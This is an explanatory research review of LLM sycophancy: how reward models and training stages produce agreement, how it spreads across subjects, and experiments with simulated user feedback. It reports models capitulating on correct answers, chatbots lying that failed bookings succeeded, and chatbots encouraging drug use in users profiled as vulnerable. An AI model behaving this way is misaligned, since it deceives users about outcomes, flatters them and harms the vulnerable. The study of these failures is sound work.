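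The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored answers that agreed with a user's misconception above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answers higher 45% of the time. A developer who wants approval to favour accuracy therefore has a good reason to make the base policy explain its corrections, whether or not the reward model changes.

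Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The preference data left open whether raters favour agreement out of kindness or because they share the user's mistake. Kindness, if it were the main reason, would probably matter about as much for easy misconceptions as for hard ones, so the dependence on difficulty suggests that the persuasive answers fooled some of these raters, who could not look anything up. The raters also had not written the prompts, and people defending their own beliefs may have other motives.

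The researchers then optimised answers against the Claude 2 reward model, with mixed results. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to follow users' wrong guesses or repeat their mistakes about who had written a poem. But it picked even less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation it was scoring. In a harder test, they sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the most difficult misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time.

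Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. The model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. With the same reward model, the poem mistakes had become rarer under best-of-N selection. Papadatos and Freedman's results with Starling-RM had a similar mismatch between the two procedures. In Anthropic's case, the procedures started from different models, which may be enough to explain the mismatch. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so this stage can't have been the only source of its sycophancy.

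A reward can favour agreement even when it isn't based on anyone's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They had Claude write a grading rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

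The researchers then trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, some on these rubrics and others on rubrics for the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test prompts and the second with 36.9%. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10, and the first group's final rate was higher for all 20 values. Since the team had selected those values for their likely effect, the result demonstrates a mechanism but is only weak evidence of how common it is. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

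### Scores at each stage of training

If preference training creates sycophancy, a model should have little of it before that stage and much more after it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) on three families of open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The developers of all three publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each major training stage.

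The researchers used three benchmarks. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces rebuttals, some with invented evidence. The score is how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. In a benchmark by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and views and then asks which of two positions the model supports. A score of 50% is neutral, since a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. For the third benchmark, ELEPHANT, Yang's team averaged four measures of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

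| Benchmark | Model | Base model (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
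| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

(The base model here is the pretrained model, before SFT, and not the base policy.)

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92% of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The large increases on ELEPHANT, of 27 to 35 points, had appeared by the end of SFT. SycEval scores were lower after SFT than in the base models, though SmolLM3's fell to 24.5% in an intermediate stage before more than doubling during SFT.

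This is good evidence that preference training did not create most of the sycophancy in these models, but the 92% figure overstates the case because the scores don't start from zero. Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and preference training accounts for 7.2 of those points, more than a third. It also roughly doubled the odds of agreement, from 5.6 to 11.5. Doubling the odds raises a model's agreement from 30% to 46%, but from 90% to only 95%. When a model already agrees most of the time, even a reward that clearly favours agreement can change its score very little. This argument doesn't apply to SmolLM3, whose scores stayed level or fell.

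The largest increase after SFT came during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), when OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points. In RLVR, a program checks the answers, so approval is supposed to play no part, and solving an equation correctly has no obvious connection with siding with a conservative or a liberal.

The comparison can show when the score rose but not why. The score leaves out replies without a clear position, so it could have risen because the model began to take positions on questions where it had previously hedged. RLVR also does not reliably produce such a rise. Tülu 3 gained 1.5 points on the same benchmark during its RLVR stage, and OLMo 3's ELEPHANT score fell slightly.

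### Deference and capitulation

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours that models acquire at different times. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B" placed before a question. The second is capitulation, in which a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with seven or eight billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions so they could read the probability of each option directly.

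Most earlier work counted how often a model changed its answer. Yao's team split this into firmness, which is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one before the user says anything, and push, which is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{firmness} = \ln\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{firmness before} - \text{lead after}$$

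A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push towards it is at least as large as the lead of the model's original answer. Suppose a base model gives option C a probability of 60% and option B 20%, a lead of 1.1 in log-odds. A push of 2 towards B changes the answer. After further training, the model gives C 98% and B 1%, a lead of 4.6. The same push no longer changes the answer, and a researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that the model had become less deferential.

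Something similar happened in the real models. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, usually with little gain in accuracy. The later checkpoints therefore changed their answers less often in response to a claim in the prompt, even though the claims pushed them at least as strongly.

Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others. A professor's claim moved it more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons for each of five lineages on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same source had more influence on both the base model and its released descendant.

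In base models, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim, so it would be a stretch to conclude that these models simply defer to people. The professor's or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of mentioning an option, compared with between two and four in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. So the tendency to favor a suggested answer begins in pretraining, but later training strengthened the part of it that depends on who is speaking.

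Capitulation developed differently. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models gave up 20% or fewer of their answers at almost every level of firmness, and close to none of their firmest ones. Released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

When the user named an alternative instead, the models trained beyond the base stage switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them switched nearly as often from firm answers as from shaky ones. Yao and colleagues reasonably call this compliance, since a model weighing the evidence should switch less often when its answer is firmer. The exception was Qwen2.5's released version, which switched on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter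 of its firmest.

The models already capitulated by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most, and preference training reduced capitulation. In OLMo 2, capitulation increased at every stage. These results come from two-turn exchanges in which the model answers with a single letter, so a model that reasons at length before replying might behave differently.

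Deference to the prompt matters more in products that store information about their users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user before a question and measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models. The description increased it in every model, by an average of 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect. A stored profile is thus something like the separate vector that Kalimeris's recommender keeps for each user, and it can let a chatbot tailor agreement to the individual without further training. The profiles were synthetic and didn't change during the test, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a profile and a real user's preferences would strengthen each other over time.

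### Why the studies disagree

The distinction between the two behaviours explains some of the confusing results in the literature. Yao and colleagues report that Perez's team found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not add to or remove this tendency. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Yang's result for base models, 71% to 72%, is consistent with Perez's.

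These opinion tests don't measure whether a model abandons its own answers. They may not even measure deference in base models, which are trained to continue text. Given a biography of someone with firm political views, a base model may express those views only because they are the most likely continuation.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured capitulation and seem to attribute it to preference training, the stage that Yang's team found not to be responsible. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged the answers with 11 prompts, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its answers after SFT and 32% after preference training, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR.

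Yang's team tested the same two checkpoints and found an increase of only 3.3 points on SycEval. The higher starting point doesn't explain the difference, because the odds of giving way rose about 3.5-fold in Yao's study and only 1.15-fold in Yang's. The type of pressure probably matters more. A blunt objection gives a model no reason to change its answer, whereas SycEval's rebuttals include fabricated arguments and citations. SycEval also presents half of its rebuttals before the question, so its score combines deferring to a user's claim with abandoning an answer already given. This may also be why Yang's base models have such high scores while Yao's base models mostly kept their answers.

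The studies agree on the direction of change more than their titles suggest. Preference training made OLMo 3 capitulate more often in both Blank's and Yang's tests. It made Tülu 3 capitulate slightly less often in Blank's tests, and Yang and Yao also found a decrease. The effect seems to depend on the training recipe, and Blank's team traces it to the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers.

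The results for base models are harder to reconcile. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, including a user's guess, wrongly answered examples and a false earlier reply from the assistant. They counted how many correct answers changed to the one the cue suggested. Llama 3.1 changed 11 answers as a base model and about 5,950 after further training. Three other base models changed between 1% and 4% as many answers as their further-trained versions.

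Qwen2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 changes in the base model and about 3,680 in the trained one. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference, but they could not test it.

Yao and colleagues suggest that counts of changed answers miss the deference already present in base models. This can't fully explain the conflict with Gupta's team, because in Yao's own data base models generally changed their answers more often than their trained descendants when a user's guess came before the question, and both studies include Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Gupta's team counted changes only among questions that a model first answered correctly, and gave base models the same prompts as the trained ones, so a base model that struggled with the format would have had few correct answers to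 change. But Yao's team also ran base models in a chat format and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour, and the conflict between the studies remains unresolved.

Gupta's measurements of the models' activations fit Yao's account better than the counts do. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a base model's activations to predict which questions its trained version would get wrong because of a cue. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the classifier ranked a random pair of questions correctly 70% of the time, against 54% when they removed the suggestion. For the other cues, the figures were 54% and 52%. So base models seem to represent a user's suggestion in a way that later training builds on, even if they seldom act on it in Gupta's test.

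### How far this clears human preferences

Yang and colleagues support their conclusion by analyzing the training data. For 450 opinion questions, they compared a model's internal activations when it agreed with the user and when it gave the other answer. The average difference defines a "sycophancy direction", and they measured how far each training example pointed along it.

SFT and preference training examples had similar average scores, although preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. The researchers infer that most of the sycophantic material models are trained on comes from SFT.

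In preference training, models learn from the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, so a trait that both share equally has no effect. The relevant comparison is therefore between the two answers in each pair, rather than between averages. By that measure the preference data do favour sycophancy, since chosen answers scored higher on it than rejected ones in all three families. Blank and colleagues found that training OLMo 3 to imitate the chosen answers alone increased capitulation less than half as much as training on the pairs. A small amount of preference data can therefore have a larger effect than its volume suggests.

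The direction is also an imprecise measure. High-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so it may partly measure cheerfulness. When the researchers added it to the models' activations at high strength, the models leaned towards answering "Agree" even where agreeing with the user meant choosing "Disagree". In OLMo 3, adding the direction this way raised the judged sycophancy of open-ended replies by only 0.8 points out of 100, well within the margin of error.

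A more basic problem with using these models to argue that human preferences aren't to blame is that humans supplied few of the preferences. According to Blank and colleagues, a GPT-based judge chose between the answers in Tülu 3's preference data. For nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers labelled an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as chosen and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version as rejected without anyone judging them, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. Neither the small effects in Yang's table nor the rise in OLMo 3 therefore shows whether thumbs-up clicks would be harmful.

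Human approval may also have had an earlier influence, through the SFT data. Frontier chatbots that had themselves gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of that data. If approval made them more agreeable, a new model could learn the habit by imitating them before its own preference training began. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. As a first check, they scored a public dataset of human preferences, which was lower on the sycophancy direction than either the SFT or the preference data. This is some evidence against the idea, but it again relies on average scores. A better test would be to fine-tune the same base model separately on answers from versions of one chatbot saved before and after its preference training.

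Yang's models have three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and Blank's team found that larger models often capitulated more. This difference in size is less worrying than it may appear, because Yao and colleagues ran part of their test on models of up to 72 billion parameters and found the same pattern of push and firmness.

The amount of preference training and the source of the ratings are bigger differences. Each of these open models went through one published round of preference training, starting from a checkpoint that was already sycophantic. A company that repeatedly retrains on its own users' reactions applies the same preferences each time, and Chatbot Arena data suggest that users' preference for agreement can be strongest where agreement does the most harm. None of these studies isolated the effect of approval, which would require training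 separate copies of one SFT checkpoint on users' ratings of their own conversations, on independent people's ratings of the same answers, and on checks of accuracy.

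## Experiments on spread to unrelated topics

The developers of OLMo, Tülu and SmolLM trained their models on a wide mix of subjects, so a rise in agreement with users between two checkpoints can't show that the habit spread from one subject to another. A chatbot rewarded for agreeing with users about wages might also start agreeing with them about medicine, or it might develop a different fault, such as lying. And because everyone uses the same model, a style that pleases one group of users might appear in everyone else's answers.

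### How a reward for agreeing can carry over

A reward model computes its scores from features that many prompts share. An invented example with two features shows what can follow.

Suppose raters compare answers only about wages, and agreeing answers win 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1. One feature is active whenever an answer agrees with the user. The other is active only when an answer agrees with the user about wages. In these data the two always occur together, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the raters' choices equally well:

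$$w_{\text{agree}} + w_{\text{wages}} = 1$$

The reward model would be neutral about agreement on medical questions if all the weight were on the wages feature. If all the weight were on the general feature, it would predict that agreement also wins 73% of medical comparisons. Both weightings fit the ratings equally well, so the weights the model learns depend on the training method. Gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally at every step and stops when each reaches 0.5, which is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Only the general feature is active on a medical question, so the agreeing answer's reward is 0.5 higher. The model therefore predicts that agreement wins 62% of the time, even though nobody has rated a medical answer.

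If the base policy agrees with 30% of false beliefs on both subjects, training at pressure 1 raises this to 54% for wages and 41% for medicine. (Kalimeris's recommender carried a liking for mountain biking over to motor racing in much the same way.)

The spread grows with the number of subjects that favour agreement. If raters on subject $i$ give agreement a lead of $t_i$, and there are $n$ subjects, the smallest-weight solution is

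$$w_{\text{agree}} = \frac{t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n}{n+1}$$

If raters favour agreement by 1 on each of nine subjects, the general weight is 0.9, and the agreeing answer has a predicted win rate of 71% on a tenth subject. But if they favour agreement by 1 on wages and correction by 1 on medicine, the general weight is zero and neither preference spreads to other subjects.

The result also depends on how the model represents the answers. If the wages feature were twice as large as the general one, the general weight would fall to 0.2 and the predicted win rate on medicine to 55%. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect some spread, but experiments are needed to measure how much. The policy can also spread a habit to other subjects, even when the reward model rewards it on only one, because the same parameters produce every answer.

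### The same habit on new subjects

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic answers to either legal or medical questions. In one training example, a user called David believes that people with high blood sugar can lower their insulin dose without seeing a doctor, and the answer begins "Absolutely". The researchers then counted sycophantic answers to 256 questions in each of several other subjects, including finance, security and sport. To compare models that had learned sycophancy to very different degrees, they varied settings such as the learning rate, which ranged over six orders of magnitude.

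They placed each percentage on a bell-curve scale, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, and fitted a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new subject}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained subject}})$$

For sycophancy, the line had $\alpha$ close to 0 and $\beta$ close to 1, so a model that was sycophantic on 80% of legal questions was sycophantic on roughly 80% of financial ones. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation in the new subjects.

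Unsafe advice spread less completely than sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same models on dangerous medical or sporting advice given to people who had expressed no false belief. OLMo 3, trained on medicine and tested on extreme sports, had a slope of 0.82. If its line passed through zero, a rise from 50% to 84% in medicine would go with a rise from 50% to 79% in sport. Updating only the last three layers of the network reduced the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects, but made no such difference for sycophancy. They suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

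That is strong evidence that sycophancy can spread between subjects, but the setup made spread easy. In the published legal and medical examples, the user gives a first name and then says "I believe that". All the sycophancy data came from one source, so a model may have learned to agree with anyone who writes this way. The training answers were also all sycophantic, whereas human comparisons favour agreement far more weakly and favour correction on some kinds of claim.

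Even truthful examples can teach a model to agree too much. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In every example the user proposed a correct solution, and the answer praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through it. The model learned to confirm incorrect solutions too.

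To see whether they could prevent this, the researchers added an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct", and removed it for testing. Most such instructions reduced false agreement on the divisor problems and other tasks, which implies that ordinary training had spread the habit beyond the divisor problems. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked poorly, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. However, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the method much less effective.

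This result matters for human approval because much of the preference for agreement in the data that Bhattacharjee's team analysed occurred where the user was right. If a model sees too few users who are wrong, rewarding it for agreeing with users who are right may teach it to agree even with those who are wrong.

In these tests, instructions to praise the user made the trained model less gushing, but most of them left its false agreement unchanged or increased it. A developer could therefore remove a model's flattering tone without reducing its false agreement.

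### Resistance can spread too

If models represent agreement as something general, training against it on some questions should reduce it on others. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five base models with a five-part reward, including one part for resisting pressure and one for factual correctness. On a separate benchmark, SycophancyEval, the training reduced the models' tendency to follow an answer suggested in the prompt by up to 17 percentage points, although it had not included that form of pressure. However, they also report that each part of the reward governed an independent aspect of behaviour, so a developer could not reward one aspect and expect all the others to improve.

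Other tests change the questions and keep the pressure similar. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model on science and reasoning questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The model is trained to give the same reply it gave without that suggestion, then tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) reports that resistance learned on one set of science questions carried over to a harder set, though the two sets are fairly similar.

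*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on types of sycophancy, datasets or challenge wordings that differed from those in training. The paper's own method did better than the alternatives but still reached only 36.2% accuracy, compared with 25.3% for best-of-N selection and 18.7% for prompting.

### Capitulation from neutral-looking data

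A model can also learn to abandon correct answers even when its training data contain almost no examples of this. Blank and colleagues found this while investigating why OLMo 3 gave up correct answers much more often after preference training.

OLMo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs in which the larger Qwen3 model's answer was labeled as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on different parts of this data, then challenged the retrained models' correct answers without suggesting another answer.

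| Further training | Correct answers given up (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| All the preference data | 31.6 |
| Only the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 21.1 |
| Only the Qwen pairs | 38.1 |
| Qwen pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6 |

(The paper's main text gives 35% for the Qwen pairs.)

The explanation lies in the two models that wrote the answers. If model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

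$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This reward is high for text that $C$ is more likely to write than $R$ is. On most prompts, that text is a better answer. But under the same challenges, the larger Qwen model abandons 13.6% of its correct answers, while the smaller one abandons only 0.6%. A student trained to resemble the larger model and differ from the smaller one can learn this tendency along with the other differences.

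To test the idea, the researchers trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the capitulation rates of the two models in each pair explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model capitulates more than the larger one, and the student capitulated more when the smaller model wrote the chosen answers (18%) than when the larger one did (12%). It is therefore hard to attribute the whole effect to students copying a more capable model.

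The Tülu results support the same conclusion with another starting model. Tülu 3 gave up 11% of its answers after SFT and 7% after its official preference training. When the researchers kept the prompts but used answers from the two Qwen models, the figure rose to 27%. In OLMo 3, six other preference-learning methods also produced rates between 32% and 45%, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

They then looked for examples that could have taught the habit directly. Only 4% of the data had more than one turn, and an automated search found 11 cases in which a user corrected a fact. In these, the user typically asked the model to add something it had missed, and both answers complied. Separately, they used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether answers endorsed the user's stance, and found that 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones did. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false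 premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

So these data visibly favoured correcting people. Shapira's mathematical analysis predicts amplification when a reward favours agreement on a given prompt, but here the student model gave in more on prompts quite unlike those it was trained on. Even a careful audit that counted agreeable answers would have found no problem with this dataset.

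Filtering the training data also failed. The researchers measured how the model's internal activations changed between the checkpoints before and after preference training, then scored each training pair by how closely it pointed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce capitulation. In the work that introduced this method, removing 30,000 pairs had cut the rate of a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. The researchers also used a second method to find pairs that favoured what a model would say if told to yield to social pressure. Training on the top 25,000 of these pairs raised capitulation by less than three points more than training on 25,000 random ones.

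The reason seems to be that nearly every pair carries a little of the difference between the two writers. Students trained on random samples of the Qwen pairs gave up 14% of their answers after 10,000 pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000. If any 75,000 pairs can produce the full effect, removing the worst 60,000 from a much larger dataset won't prevent it.

When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, which left little room for preference training to increase the rate; afterward it was 96.7%. Swapping the labels does not solve the problem, because it taught the student to imitate the weaker model, and its accuracy on the full exam fell from 56% to 39%. The experiment also tested only students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions.

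People also did not choose between the answers. Human votes could have a similar effect if voters usually preferred one model's answers and that model also capitulated more. With many competing models, these differences would partly cancel out, as they may have in the GPT-4.1 pairs. When users rate the answers of a single released model, the liked and disliked answers both come from that model, so this mechanism is a greater concern for side-by-side tests of two models than for ordinary thumbs-up clicks.

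### From agreeing to other faults

Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly much more widely. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), cited by Mukherjee and colleagues, reports this effect in a model that had learned to game its score on harmless tasks. Gaming a score resembles approval-seeking in that both produce answers that score well without being good, but the training examples showed ways to game the score rather than flattery.

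Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, found that training for sycophancy caused little spread of this type. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS and Qwen models on answers that agreed with users' opinions, then tested whether the models repeated common falsehoods, complied with harmful requests, lied on factual questions or expressed harmful values in open-ended replies. Rates of these behaviors rose by less than five percentage points. Three of the four models did become significantly more sensitive to signs that an AI researcher had written the prompt, so the training was strong enough to have some effect.

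Wang and colleagues (2026), who supplied the sycophancy data for Mukherjee's experiments, nevertheless report that sycophancy can induce emergent misalignment. The content of the training answers may explain the difference. Agreeing with a stranger's politics harms nobody directly, but in Wang's examples the assistant endorses giving confidential documents to a competitor and changing an insulin dose without advice. A model trained on these examples learns both to agree and to give dangerous advice, and either habit could be the one that spreads to unrelated topics.

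Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that training models to be warm and empathetic also made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Their experiment is closer to what training on approval might do, because raters tended to prefer a warmer tone in answers to requests for personal advice.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the clearest case of a habit spreading from one group's answers to everyone's. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors and became more common with later models.

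At the time, ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and one option was Nerdy. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt included an instruction to use playful language but didn't mention any creatures. However, OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage this personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problems.

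The company applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions of goblins grew under that prompt during training, they grew by nearly the same proportion without it. Goblins can still be rare in ordinary answers because they started out rare, but we would expect proportional growth if the policy had learned a general tendency to use the word. If it had divided the change equally between a general habit and a Nerdy-only one, as in the wages example, a ninefold rise under the Nerdy prompt would have come with only a threefold rise elsewhere.

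Training on the model's own answers probably helped entrench the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful answer containing a creature word, the word appears more often in new answers, and developers include some of those answers in the next set of SFT examples. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and unusually many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had by then retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

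The goblin case shows that a trait can pass from a reward into the example answers used to train a later model, a route that Yang's team could not trace in open models. It also shows that applying a reward in only one setting doesn't always keep the resulting habit there, at least when the prompt for that setting doesn't name the habit.

This is a company's account of its own product. OpenAI did not report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward, which would have measured how many mentions of goblins that reward caused. It also does not say that the reward came from users' approval. Users chose the Nerdy style, but nothing suggests that they gave a thumbs-up to responses for mentioning goblins. Complaints from some users that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar first led OpenAI to look at the model's verbal tics.

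### How much of this concerns approval

None of these experiments trained a model on people's approval of answers about one subject and then tested it on another. There is convincing evidence that agreement spreads across subjects in models trained to imitate sycophantic answers. The linear example gives a reason to expect the same from training on approval, especially if raters favour agreement on most subjects, but real ratings contain a weaker and more mixed preference for agreement.

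The best-controlled experiment on spread to other traits used preference pairs, as approval training often does, but its labels came from a rule about model size rather than human approval. The measured effect was also quite specific, in that OLMo 3 became more willing to drop its answers. In Baek's tests, the sycophantic models hardly became more dishonest or harmful. I would not infer from either result that training on thumbs-up clicks makes a chatbot broadly untrustworthy.

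The goblin case shows that rewarding a model in a small share of conversations can change its behavior in the others. To test whether one group's approval has this effect, a developer could train one copy of a model on that group's ratings alone and a second copy on the same answers with the ratings shuffled, then compare their answers to users outside the group. Leaving medical questions out of both training sets, then asking them, would also test whether the effect spreads to new subjects.

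## Experiments that train models on simulated feedback

To compare real ratings with shuffled ones, researchers would need a working chatbot, its users and its training pipeline, which few people outside the companies have. Some researchers have instead used language models to simulate the users. They can then choose what each user approves of, how often to retrain the chatbot, and whether each round uses new or old ratings, none of which an outsider can vary in ChatGPT. Simulation also avoids exposing real people to terrible advice. Because the researchers decide what the simulated users like, these experiments can show how training on a preference changes the chatbot, but not how many real people share that preference.

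### Learning to please scripted users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots in four settings. In the first, users tell a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling or theft. In the second, they want to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails every time and they can't see the error. In the third, they are unsure whether to try something harmful and decide after reading the chatbot's reply. In the fourth, they ask political questions that reveal their views.

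The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round it held new conversations, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both with KTO, a method that needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, not pairs of answers. Each new round began with the updated chatbot, which made the process a small-scale version of batched retraining.

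Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged gambling and drug use, the political chatbot agreed with users no matter how extreme their views were, and the advice chatbot stopped mentioning risks. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of booking. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

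The booking result is due in large part to the setup. The researchers told the chatbot that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, and told the rater that users don't like errors. The advice setting is also artificial. Users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot earned higher ratings by persuading them. This is a small version of the incentive to influence users in the mathematical models. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, which should strengthen that incentive, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns.

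Some behaviors learned in one setting also appeared in others. A chatbot trained only on giving advice also lied consistently about bookings, though other combinations of settings showed less spread. This test is closer to training on human approval than most other experiments on how behaviors spread, although the approval came from a language model.

### Different answers for a vulnerable few

At first, every user of the therapy chatbot rewarded it for encouraging their bad habit. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users still rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded advice against the habit. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

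Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The researchers also tested a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users on two profiles of a man who was exhausted at work and three days off methamphetamine. It urged him to take the drug when the profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but advised against it when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

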